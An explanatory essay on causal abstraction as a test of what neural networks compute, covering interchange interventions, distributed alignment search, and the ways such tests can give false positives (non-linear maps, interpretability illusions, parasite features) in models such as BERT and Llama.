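CFL would count two neural states as the same desire only if producing either one gave the same probabilities for some chosen behaviour. Wanting to stay dry and wanting to look smart might fall into one class if the behaviour is taking an umbrella. Researchers would need enough different behaviours to tell these desires apart. They would also need to vary the person's beliefs, because wanting to stay dry has little effect on someone who expects sunshine.

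An exact transformation would require a map from neural states to beliefs, desires and intentions. The high-level model would have to give the right probabilities under every allowed intervention, including those that change a belief and a desire together. A constructive abstraction would also need a separate block of neurons for each high-level variable, which is hard to satisfy if the same neurons contribute to several beliefs and desires.

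The choice of interventions matters a great deal here. Suppose a person takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain. This could be a simple habit, or the person could believe that it will rain and want to stay dry. The two models agree about some interventions and disagree about others:

| Intervention on a day with a dry forecast | If it is a habit | If it is a goal |
|---|---|---|
| change the forecast to rain | takes the umbrella | takes the umbrella |
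| also convince the person that the umbrella leaks | takes the umbrella | takes a raincoat instead |
| change the forecast and pay the person to arrive wet | takes the umbrella | leaves it at home |

If interventions can change only the forecast, both models can pass, as long as the person normally trusts the umbrella and wants to stay dry. Before attributing a goal to the person, researchers should therefore check that the behaviour changes when the person learns of a better way to achieve that goal, and when the goal itself changes.

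A model that passes all these tests could still fail for interventions on the brain. A drug might strengthen the desire to stay dry but also make the person drowsy enough to forget the umbrella. The belief-desire model would then mispredict the drug's effect, although it correctly predicted the effects of forecasts and payments. That failure may not matter to an employer, who can influence people only by informing and paying them, but it would matter to a psychiatrist.

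## How is causal abstraction used to test what a neural network computes?

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, also called neurons. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in earlier layers. A researcher can read any activation, change it, and rerun the program with everything else the same. This makes a model of the network easier to test than a model of a person in terms of beliefs and desires, because nobody can read and set every neuron in a person's brain.

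Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, contrast this with the weather and the brain, where such precision is impossible. They also point out that any network's program already provides a complete causal account of it, because the program contains every equation. But there are far too many equations for anyone to understand.

Causal abstraction can test a simpler account of what a network computes. The low-level model is the network, with its activations as variables. The high-level model is an algorithm that the network may implement, with a few understandable variables. The test is whether each variable in the algorithm has a part of the network that plays its role. Matching the algorithm's answers is not enough, because different algorithms can solve the same task.

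### Copying a value from one run to another

Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers correctly, and we suspect that it carries the one, as children learn to do at school. The algorithm then has a variable for the carry, which is 1 if the units digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of interpreting networks, test this hypothesis with *interchange interventions*. One of them works like this:

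1. Run the network on 17 + 25, the *base* input. The carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run it on 30 + 47, the *source* input, where the carry is 0. Record the activations that supposedly hold the carry.
3. Run it on 17 + 25 again, but replace those activations with the recorded ones and let the network finish.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. With a carry of 0, the tens digits give 3 and the units digit is still 2, so the algorithm's answer is 32.

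If the network also answers 32, the trial supports the hypothesis. An answer of 42 would suggest that the copied activations don't control the carry. An answer of 77, the sum of the source numbers, would suggest that they contain much more than the carry.

Using many sources also tests whether the intervention is ambiguous. The sums 30 + 47, 52 + 16 and 61 + 28 all have a carry of 0 but produce different activations, so each realises the same macro-state in a different way. If the carry is a valid macro-variable, copying it from any of them into 17 + 25 should give 32, as interventional consistency requires.

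*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of trials in which the two outputs agree:

IIA = trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's / all trials.

If IIA is 1 for every variable, all the tested interventions have the same effect at both levels, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains. Lower scores are harder to interpret, because an IIA of 0.9 could mean either that failures are scattered at random or that interventions using one kind of source input always fail. In the second case, the average hides an ambiguous intervention, much as an averaged transition matrix does.

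The choice of trials also affects the score. If the source is random, copying the carry should change the answer only about half the time, so a network unaffected by the intervention will still often give the expected answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore choose the sources for half of the addition trials so that the tens digits match the base but the carry differs, such as 11 + 71 for the base 17 + 75. They use random sources for the other half.

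### Information that is present but unused

An older method, *probing*, trains a separate model to read some property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", with an added neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the rest of the model. A probe can read the subject's gender from it perfectly, but copying its value from a sentence about a man into one about a woman leaves the output unchanged, which shows that the model doesn't use this neuron.

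A probe can show that a network's activations correlate with a variable, just as weather records link low barometer readings to storms. An interchange intervention changes the activations to test whether they affect the output, much like holding the barometer's needle at "low" to see whether a storm follows.

The intervention test needs a hypothesis to start from. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers first propose what the network computes and then search for where it does so. Causal feature learning works in the opposite direction, building macro-variables from data about effects. If a network's own variables don't correspond to any human concept, researchers may test many algorithms without proposing the right one.

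### A task with two equalities

The standard example is the *hierarchical equality* task. The input is four objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The obvious algorithm computes L, whether the first pair matches, and R, whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether L and R are equal. The table shows one interchange intervention on L:

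| | Objects | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | square, square, triangle, pentagon | yes | no | no |
| source | square, triangle, pentagon, pentagon | no | yes | no |
| base with L copied from the source | square, square, triangle, pentagon | no | no | yes |

The correct answer is "no" for both inputs, but the algorithm predicts "yes" after the intervention. So the network would fail this trial if the copied activations only carried over the source's answer.

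The trial also distinguishes the algorithm from an alternative that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. The first object is a square in both inputs, so copying its identity would leave the alternative's output at "no".

In *Causal Abstraction* (2023; journal version 2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement the algorithm. Three shapes allow 81 possible inputs, and so 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs for testing one equality. Testing both equalities, L and R, together, each with its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

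To see why, suppose a single number represents each object. Half of the neurons in the first layer hold p, the difference between the first two numbers, and the other half hold q, the difference between the last two. The rest of the network computes

score = |p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q),

where ε is a small positive number. If only one pair matches, say p = 0, the score is εq, which is positive. If both pairs match, it is 0. If neither matches, it is negative as long as ε is small enough. A positive score therefore means "no", and any other score means "yes".

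With ε = 0.1 and q = 3, the score is −1.6 when p = 1 and −3.5 when p = 2. The first pair doesn't match in either of these micro-states, and they have the same effect on the answer but not on the score. L is therefore a valid cause of the answer but not of the exact score.

### Why single neurons are not enough

Nobody knows in advance which neurons in a trained network hold L, if any do. Early studies assigned each variable its own group of neurons and tried many possible groups. But there may be too many groups to try, and the same neurons may contribute to several variables.

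Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the second problem with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

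One test of whether h₁ holds the first input uses the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying the first input from the source turns the base into (1, 1), so the algorithm outputs "yes". But copying h₁ gives 0.60 from the source plus 0.94 from the base, which totals 1.54, and the network outputs "no".

The hypothesis fails only because we looked at the wrong quantities. The two neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, the two coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. We can then copy the first coordinate, reapply the rotation and let the network finish. The sum is now 1.88, and the answer is "yes".

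The example also shows that a high IIA can be misleading. Copying h₁ fails for only one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, the pair above, so the wrong alignment scores 94%. A network that always answered "no" would score 75%.

### Learning the rotation

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds a suitable rotation by training. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates to assign to each variable. For each trial, the program rotates the activations from both runs with a matrix R, swaps in the source's values for the chosen coordinates and rotates back:

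new activations = R⁻¹(chosen coordinates from the source, the rest from the base).

The network then finishes its run. The training loss is

loss = − sum over trials of log P(the algorithm's answer),

where P is the probability that the network gives that answer after the intervention. Gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the loss, adjusts R while the network's own weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching, another name for interchange intervention, in a transformed set of coordinates.

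Choosing the number of coordinates by hand means repeating the search for each size. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, replaces this step with a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each coordinate to copy. The program learns the mask along with the rotation.

DAS looks for the rotation most favourable to the hypothesis, so researchers should measure IIA on pairs of inputs that they did not use in training. A low score may mean that the network does not compute the variable, or that the researcher chose the wrong layer, too few coordinates or too simple a transformation.

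Constructive abstraction requires a separate block of low-level variables for each high-level variable. DAS relaxes this requirement so that the blocks need to be separate only after an invertible transformation, called the *alignment map*. Two concepts can then share neurons, as in the earlier example where A = N₁ + N₂ and B = N₁ − N₂. Because the map is invertible, the map itself loses no information.

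Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call the result a distributed abstraction. They point out that the usual test is weaker than strong abstraction in another way, because it sets variables only to values that arise when the network processes real inputs. They also prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task passes the test for any algorithm that solves it.

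### A common framework for interpretability methods

Copying a rotated coordinate produces new activations that depend partly on the old ones, so it is not an intervention in the ordinary sense. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extend the theory to cover such operations.

For example, setting the tens digit of a number to 7 turns 345 into 375 and 120 into 170. The result depends on the old number, but the operation still behaves like setting a variable. Setting the tens digit and the units digit gives the same result in either order, and setting the tens digit twice keeps only the later value. Flipping a bit fails the second condition, because flipping it twice restores the original value.

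They prove that any set of operations with the same algebra as ordinary interventions can be treated as interventions on separate variables in a transformed model. They use this result to define the *features* of a network, which can be single neurons, directions in activation space or something non-linear. Which of these is useful is an empirical question.

They also show that three steps are enough to turn a network into an algorithm: ignoring some variables, merging others into blocks, and merging the values of each block. For the handmade equality network, the first step ignores the neurons that have no counterpart in the algorithm. The second merges the neurons that hold p into one variable, and the last merges all the non-zero values of p into "doesn't match".

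Many existing methods fit this framework. For example:

| Method | What it does | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| causal mediation analysis | measures how much of an input's effect passes through a component | a chain of three variables: input, component, output |
| LIME | fits a simple model to a network's outputs for similar inputs | a chain of two variables: input, output |
| sparse autoencoders | describe activations with many features, few of them active at once | a transformation learned without an algorithm |
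| DAS | learns a rotation | a transformation learned with an algorithm |

LIME compares only inputs and outputs, even if its simple model has a detailed internal structure, so it can't distinguish two networks that behave alike but work differently inside.

The framework also covers approximate abstractions. A researcher chooses how to compare the two outputs, how often to try each intervention and how to summarise the results. IIA checks for exact matches and averages the results. Someone worried about safety might prefer to look at the worst case, because a good average can hide it. The framework makes these choices explicit, but describing a method within it doesn't show that its findings are correct.

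### Early results, from a toy task to BERT

Interchange interventions on language models date from 2020, when Geiger and colleagues used them to study a version of BERT. In 2021 they connected the method to the theory of causal abstraction. By 2022 they had turned it into a training objective that encourages networks to implement a chosen algorithm.

The first tests of DAS, in 2023, used small networks that had learned the hierarchical equality task. The next table gives the best IIA in the first layer for three hypotheses. Guessing would score about 0.50.

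| What the network stores | DAS | Best group of neurons found by search |
|---|---|---|
| both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| the first equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| the identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried the arrangement of single neurons closest to the learned rotation. It scored 0.73 for both equalities, so the rotation made a large difference. By the third layer, DAS scored at most 0.53 for any of the three hypotheses.

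They then checked whether the coordinates for the first equality also contained the identity of the first object. A second rotation, restricted to those coordinates, scored only 0.51, so they concluded that the network stores the relation between the objects and not the objects themselves.

The other test used BERT, which has 768 activations at the chosen position in each layer. The model had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". If the sentences contain "not", the direction reverses. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second, and another for whether the sentences are negated. DAS found a perfect match in the ninth layer, with 256 coordinates for each variable.

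This time, the follow-up check showed that the coordinates for the relation between the words split into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.98. The network was storing the two words rather than the relation. The hypothesis had passed because copying both words also copies the relation between them. A perfect IIA can therefore show that a macro-variable is consistent without showing that the network stores information in that form.

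These scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the pairs used for training and each is the best of three attempts. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with separate test pairs and again found that linear maps worked well in the first layer and much worse in the third. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had also tried DAS on untrained networks. It could not raise IIA above chance in small ones, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

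### Results on larger language models

The benchmark from Mueller and colleagues applies the same tests to four openly available language models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tests use only questions that the model answers correctly without any intervention.

One task uses multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct choice and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question has choices A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source question has choices P to S and the first is correct. Copying the position from the source to the base should make the model answer A, while copying the letter should make it answer P.

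Another task concerns facts about cities. If a researcher copies only the "country" variable from a sentence about Tokyo into a question about Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Half the questions ask about the copied attribute and half about another, so a method that changes every attribute does badly.

The benchmark compares DAS with several alternatives. A researcher can copy all the activations at one point in the network, or train a mask to select the most useful neurons or sparse-autoencoder features. These are the results for Llama-3.1, as percentages in the best layer:

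| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter of the correct choice | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| position of the correct choice | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| a city's continent | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| a city's country | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| carry in addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

The perfect scores for the letter are the least informative, because the letter is also the model's output. Copying all the activations at a point where the model has already computed its answer will transfer that answer. The position is a better test, and on it DAS reached 91% in its best layer, although it averaged 77% over all layers. Its best scores were higher in the smaller models, at 93% for Gemma-2 and 100% for Qwen-2.5. But copying all the activations in Qwen-2.5 also reached 99%, so that result doesn't show that DAS isolated anything.

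DAS had the best scores overall, which is unsurprising because it was the only method that used the proposed algorithm to construct its features. Sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, which is more surprising because many researchers had hoped these autoencoders would reveal a network's natural variables.

For GPT-2 Small, the benchmark uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The proposed variables are the identity and position of the repeated name. On this task, the benchmark scores a method by its squared error in predicting how strongly the model prefers one name to the other. DAS had errors of 2.08 for identity and 2.20 for position, compared with 2.82 and 2.45 for copying the outputs of whole components.

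The evidence that the models carry the one is weak. Llama-3.1 reached 65% at best, and Mueller and colleagues judge the results for Gemma-2, where DAS reached 35%, to be no better than chance. They suggest that the results differ because Llama-3.1 reads a two-digit number as a single unit, while Gemma-2 reads each digit separately. Each model may add without a carry, or may store the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate.

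A shared task later in 2025 used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered this part of the competition, with two more flexible versions of DAS that included non-linear functions. For Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised the best score for a city's country from 64% to 79% and for its continent from 83% to 89%. The more complex version raised the score for the position of the correct choice from 91% to 94%. On the carry, the simpler version scored 65%, the same as ordinary DAS.

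Higher scores may not mean better explanations, because a flexible method can itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the network. Arad and colleagues call for more controls to rule this out. Restricting the method to linear maps would not be enough, since *Parasite Features* reports that linear maps can also pass the test with variables a model doesn't use, including in two-digit addition.

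## Can a network pass the test without computing the proposed algorithm?

A theorem by Sutter, Minder and colleagues implies that, if alignment maps are unrestricted, a network can fit a proposed algorithm perfectly without using it. Rotations and other linear maps are safer, but they can also give misleading results.

### A map that does the work itself

Suppose a network's weights act as a lookup table for all sums of two-digit numbers, so it adds without carrying. With the right alignment map, it can still pass the test for carrying the one.

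The map rewrites the activations for each sum as a list of coordinates, chosen so that any one of them is enough to identify the sum. The coordinate that supposedly holds the carry therefore does contain it, in the sense that the sum determines the carry.

Copying this coordinate from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 creates a combination that no input produces, because one coordinate identifies 30 + 47 and the rest identify 17 + 25. The map can therefore translate it back into any activations that no input produces. The algorithm predicts 32, so the map can be chosen to give activations that make the network output 32, such as some very close to those for 15 + 17. The trial then counts as a success, but the rule for changing the carry is in the map, not in the network.

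The same construction works for every pair of sums because the map never runs out of unused activations. We can list all possible sums or sentences, but the activations that lead to a given answer fill a continuous region, which contains more points than any list. For an algorithm with several steps, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer, each time leaving at least one coordinate unchanged as a record of the original input.

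The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite. This is true of text and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations makes each possible answer the clear winner.
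4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The first four are plausible for large language models. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove the second for transformers, the type of network behind these models, when the weights are random and the arithmetic is exact. They acknowledge that the third can fail, because some models can never output certain words.

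"Any algorithm" here means any algorithm that solves the task, since the network's ordinary answers have to match the algorithm's. With an unrestricted map, the test can't distinguish a sensible algorithm of this kind from an absurd one, so it is no more informative than checking the network's answers.

Allowing only linear maps blocks this construction, but it requires assuming that networks store their variables linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that they don't always do so, including studies in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A researcher can use linear maps and risk missing such variables, or use more flexible maps and risk finding variables that aren't there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

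### Untrained networks that pass

A proof that an alignment map exists doesn't show that a search would find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether one would, using maps built from reversible neural networks, which are flexible, non-linear and always invertible.

Their first task was hierarchical equality, using networks with three layers of 16 neurons. They trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and tested it on 10,000 others. The non-linear maps scored nearly 100% for the two equalities in every layer, even the third, where linear maps had done badly. The apparent location of the equalities therefore depended on the type of map.

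The same method, using the most complex map, still reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of more than 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Guessing would give about 50%.

The other main task used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. A typical input is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second sentence repeats the first or the second of the two names. Copying the variable's value from an input that repeats the first of its two names should change the answer to "Kristi".

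Only the two larger models learned this task, but the search matched models of all four sizes to the algorithm. With random weights, the match was perfect at every size. The two smaller models scored somewhat lower after full training. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet a complex map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training and even before training began. The result was fairly robust, though the search failed for one of five differently initialised copies of the largest model, and that copy had learned the task.

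The theorem doesn't cover the random networks because they don't solve the task. No map could match one of them to the algorithm in every trial. Copying an input's own activations back into the network's run on that input changes nothing, so a wrong answer stays wrong. But a random sample contains few such trials, so IIA can still be close to 100%. The high scores mean that the map has learned the task. The untrained network only supplies a scrambled record of the input and activations that lead to each answer.

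### Why the theorem does not make every result empty

Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. It requires exact knowledge of the network and its activations for every input, and nothing guarantees that a search could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Two of their experiments show that these limits matter in practice.

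One experiment tested whether the small network stores the identity of the first object. IIA stayed at around 50% with every type of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. The non-linear map could memorise a small set of trials but couldn't learn the general construction. When trained on only 1,000 trials, it scored over 99% on those trials, but when trained on 1.28 million, it never scored above 55%, even on the training trials.

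The trained network made this harder by placing the activations of similar inputs close together. In its third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same two equalities were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose equalities differed. No activations coincided in samples of 1.28 million inputs, so the information about the first object was probably still there, but it was difficult to extract.

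In the other experiment, the training and test sentences had no names in common. The original test sentences were also new, but they shared many names with the training sentences. With new names, even the complex maps failed on the random version of the largest Pythia model. On the trained version, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. This is the best evidence that a high IIA can reflect something the network has learned, provided the test inputs differ enough from the training inputs.

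### The dispute over interpretability illusions

A linear map can join two unrelated parts of a network, even though it can't assign every input its own code. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how joining unrelated parts can produce what they call an *interpretability illusion*.

Suppose, for example, that a network's input x is always 1 or −1, and the network has three neurons, a, d and s. On every input, a and d both equal x, and s is 0. The output is a + 2s, so it depends on a but not on d, and it would also change if s were ever nonzero.

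Now rotate d and s by 45 degrees and copy the coordinate that lies halfway between them from an input with x = 1 into one with x = −1:

| | a | d | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base, x = −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| source, x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| base after copying | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network uses a, but the output changes exactly as if x had changed, so the test wrongly suggests that the network keeps x in the copied coordinate. The copied coordinate takes information from d, which affects nothing, and delivers it through s, which normally does nothing. Makelov and colleagues call s a dormant parallel pathway. They conclude that researchers need more evidence before saying that the network uses the part of its activations they copied, not that copying is useless.

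Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this notion of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. As a result, the method for detecting illusions can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions observed in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

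According to *Parasite Features*, part of the reply is that a network may store a value partly in directions that later layers ignore. For example, a network might store x in two neurons that always agree, while the next layer reads only one of them. Copying the direction in which both neurons change is a natural way to transfer x, and it gives both neurons the value they would normally have for that value of x. The unread neuron's part of that direction has no effect on the output, but this does no harm.

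This seems right, so the use of ignored directions doesn't by itself discredit an explanation. But the reply doesn't justify the explanation in the table, where a pathway that never operates on real inputs produces the whole effect. The two sides may disagree less than the titles suggest, since Geiger is an author of both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of *divergent representations*, which are activations that interventions can produce but real inputs don't. Some are harmless because later layers ignore them, as with d = 0 in the table, while others are pernicious because they activate hidden pathways, as with s = 1. The map in the theorem's proof relies entirely on divergent representations, because it translates every unnatural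 combination of coordinates into activations that no input produces.

Researchers can look for divergence by comparing the activations after an intervention with natural ones. But a false explanation can also pass the test when the activations look normal.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a broader class of false explanations that includes these illusions. Each one links two directions in a network's activations:

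- A *discriminative direction* separates inputs by some feature, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman.
- A *steering direction* controls some aspect of the output, such as whether the next word is "is" or "are".

The network can normally use both directions, but the explanation is false because only the alignment map connects them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*.

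The main example starts with the model that has an added, unused neuron for the subject's gender. Let g be the neuron's value, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let n be the activation along the direction that controls the verb. The model chooses "is" if n is below 0 and "are" if n is above 0. All the subjects are singular, so we can set n to −1 for every sentence.

If a researcher copies one coordinate after an invertible linear transformation, the new activations are

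base + (reading from source − reading from base) × writing direction.

Suppose the map reads g but writes equally to g and n. Copying from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes the reading from −1 to 1, so the intervention adds 2 to both g and n. This raises n from −1 to 1, and the model chooses "are". Copying between two sentences about men changes nothing. The intervention makes the model appear to use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, which no competent model of English does.

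A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify a weak signal. A 45-degree rotation would raise n only to 0, which is on the boundary. If g were −3 or 3, the same rotation would raise n to 2 and the trick would work. Parasites are therefore less likely with rotations, but still possible.

Real sentences vary, and one amplification factor k has to suit them all. It must be large enough to push every sentence across the verb boundary when the source has the other gender, and small enough that differences between sentences of the same gender never do so. Suppose g is always within 0.1 of −1 or 1, while n stays at −1. The two groups are then at least 1.8 apart, and members of the same group differ by at most 0.2. The conditions are

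1.8k > 1 and 0.2k < 1,

so any k between about 0.56 and 5 will work. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the groups are tight enough and far enough apart, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

Both proofs assume that the network's ordinary answers match the algorithm's. This holds in the addition example below but not here, because the model correctly chooses "is" after a singular female subject. In the gender experiments, the researchers therefore required only that copying between subjects of the same gender leave the answer unchanged.

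### Finding parasites in real models

Language models already meet these conditions without an added neuron, because they separate their inputs by many features that a given task doesn't need. Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for parasites using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates all the activations, applies an invertible linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates, and leaves the others unchanged. The intervention then copies one of the two transformed coordinates.

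The gender maps were trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 new pairs. In the best layer of the language model Qwen2-1.5B, copying the subject's gender with the more flexible maps made the intended verb about 17 times as likely relative to the other verb, while ordinary rotations made it about 8 times as likely. In GPT-2 Medium, both methods made it about 12 times as likely. So a standard search with rotations can also find a mechanism that makes no sense.

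In another example, Llama 3.1 8B should judge the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" from their adjectives. But the researchers found a map that let the topic control the judgment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. Copying the topic of a sentence about breakfast into one about a concert made "negative" more likely, although both sentences were positive. On average, such interventions multiplied the odds of the intended label over the other by 37, on nouns and adjectives that weren't used to train the map. The control was imperfect, because copying between sentences on the same topic also changed these odds, by a factor of about four.

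These hypotheses are absurd, so they wouldn't fool anyone. A parasite does more damage when it supports a hypothesis that researchers find plausible.

### Does the model carry the one?

When limited to rotations, distributed alignment search found little evidence that Llama 3.1 8B uses a carry to add two-digit numbers, but the search succeeded with the slightly more flexible maps. On its own, this result would suggest that rotations had missed a variable in the model.

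Sutter, Yao and colleagues give three reasons to think that it is a parasite. They first examined the two transformed coordinates in layer 20, where the intervention worked best. They moved the activations for random sums to many points in this two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. Real sums with and without a carry were clearly separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 only when the activations moved along the other. They did the same for a genuine case, in which the verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. There, singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

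Next, they trained maps to make the carry change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to change the answer by 7, yet the maps were at least 96.6% accurate for every amount. The success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a carry in this way.

Finally, they removed the two coordinates from the model's activations and let it finish each sum. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed two random dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% over ten trials, with a variation of 0.13 points. If the model had depended on these coordinates for the carry, accuracy would probably have fallen much further. The units digits add up to 10 or more in 45% of digit pairs, so a model that stopped carrying would get nearly half its sums wrong.

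This evidence is strong but not conclusive. The drop was slightly larger than with random dimensions, so the coordinates may play some small part. Language models can also compensate for a removed component, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge, so a small drop doesn't prove that the component was unused. The experiments count against this particular explanation, but the model may still compute a carry and store it in some non-linear form.

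The definition of a parasite also has a gap. It requires the two directions to be causally unrelated in the network's normal operation, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues found "causally unrelated" hard to define and left it informal. They offer two signs of it: the features are unrelated in the training data, as gender and number are, or moving along one direction doesn't affect where the other changes the output. The first sign doesn't help with addition, because a carry should change the tens digit, so the case there depends on the geometry and the other experiments.

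### Several algorithms for one network

A network can also pass the test for several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit different parts of the same network, as Méloux and colleagues show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

Some of this non-uniqueness is harmless. If a network passes a value unchanged through three layers, copying it in any of them will work. Two algorithms may also describe the same process at different levels of detail. For example, BERT stored two words and therefore also passed the test for storing the relation between them.

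The difficulty arises when the algorithms are real rivals. Sutter, Minder and colleagues studied a task with three equalities, P, Q and R, and two ways to get the answer:

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R).

The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate values, so an intervention can distinguish them. Suppose P and Q are true and R is false. Setting "P and Q" to false makes the first algorithm's answer false. The second algorithm has no variable for "P and Q", so it makes no prediction about this intervention.

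The researchers trained small networks to use one algorithm or the other in their second layer, then tested each network for both:

| Algorithm the network learned | Map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | linear | 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | non-linear | near 1 | near 1 |
| Q and (P or R) | linear | 1.00 | about 0.65 |
| Q and (P or R) | non-linear | 1.00 | 1.00 |

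The linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear maps accepted both algorithms. An investigator who tried only one algorithm with a non-linear map would get a perfect score and have no reason to suspect that the other algorithm would get one too.

Parasites can add to the problem by allowing algorithms that a more reliable test would reject. But the two problems are separate, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out. Even if only one alignment fits an algorithm, that alignment could still be a parasite.

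### How much do the remedies help?

The simplest precaution is to restrict the alignment map. Linear maps distinguished the rival algorithms, and in the largest Pythia model their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, so they are a sensible default. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that this pattern is evidence of linear storage. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Researchers had a similar debate about probes and never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Their concern was that a complex probe may learn to compute a property itself instead of finding it in the network.

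Testing on new inputs catches maps that memorise, if the inputs are new in the right way. With the random Pythia model, new sentences with familiar names didn't reveal the memorisation, but new names did. This check is much weaker against parasites. The map that linked topic to sentiment worked on new words because the two directions exist in the model and behave the same way for words that weren't used to fit the map.

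A random-network baseline measures how high the map can score on an untrained network. If it scores 100% there, the same score on the trained network is not evidence of what that network has learned. The baseline is less useful for detecting parasites, which probably depend on directions that form during training, so a linear map could fail on the untrained network and still find a parasite in the trained one.

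A more direct control is to test an absurd hypothesis on the same trained network with the same type of map, as in the experiment where a carry changed the answer by 7. If the absurd hypothesis scores about as well as the serious one, the score doesn't support the serious one. This control requires no theory of how networks store information, but the absurd hypothesis must be clearly false and just as easy to fit. Researchers can also check whether an intervention disturbs variables it should leave unchanged.

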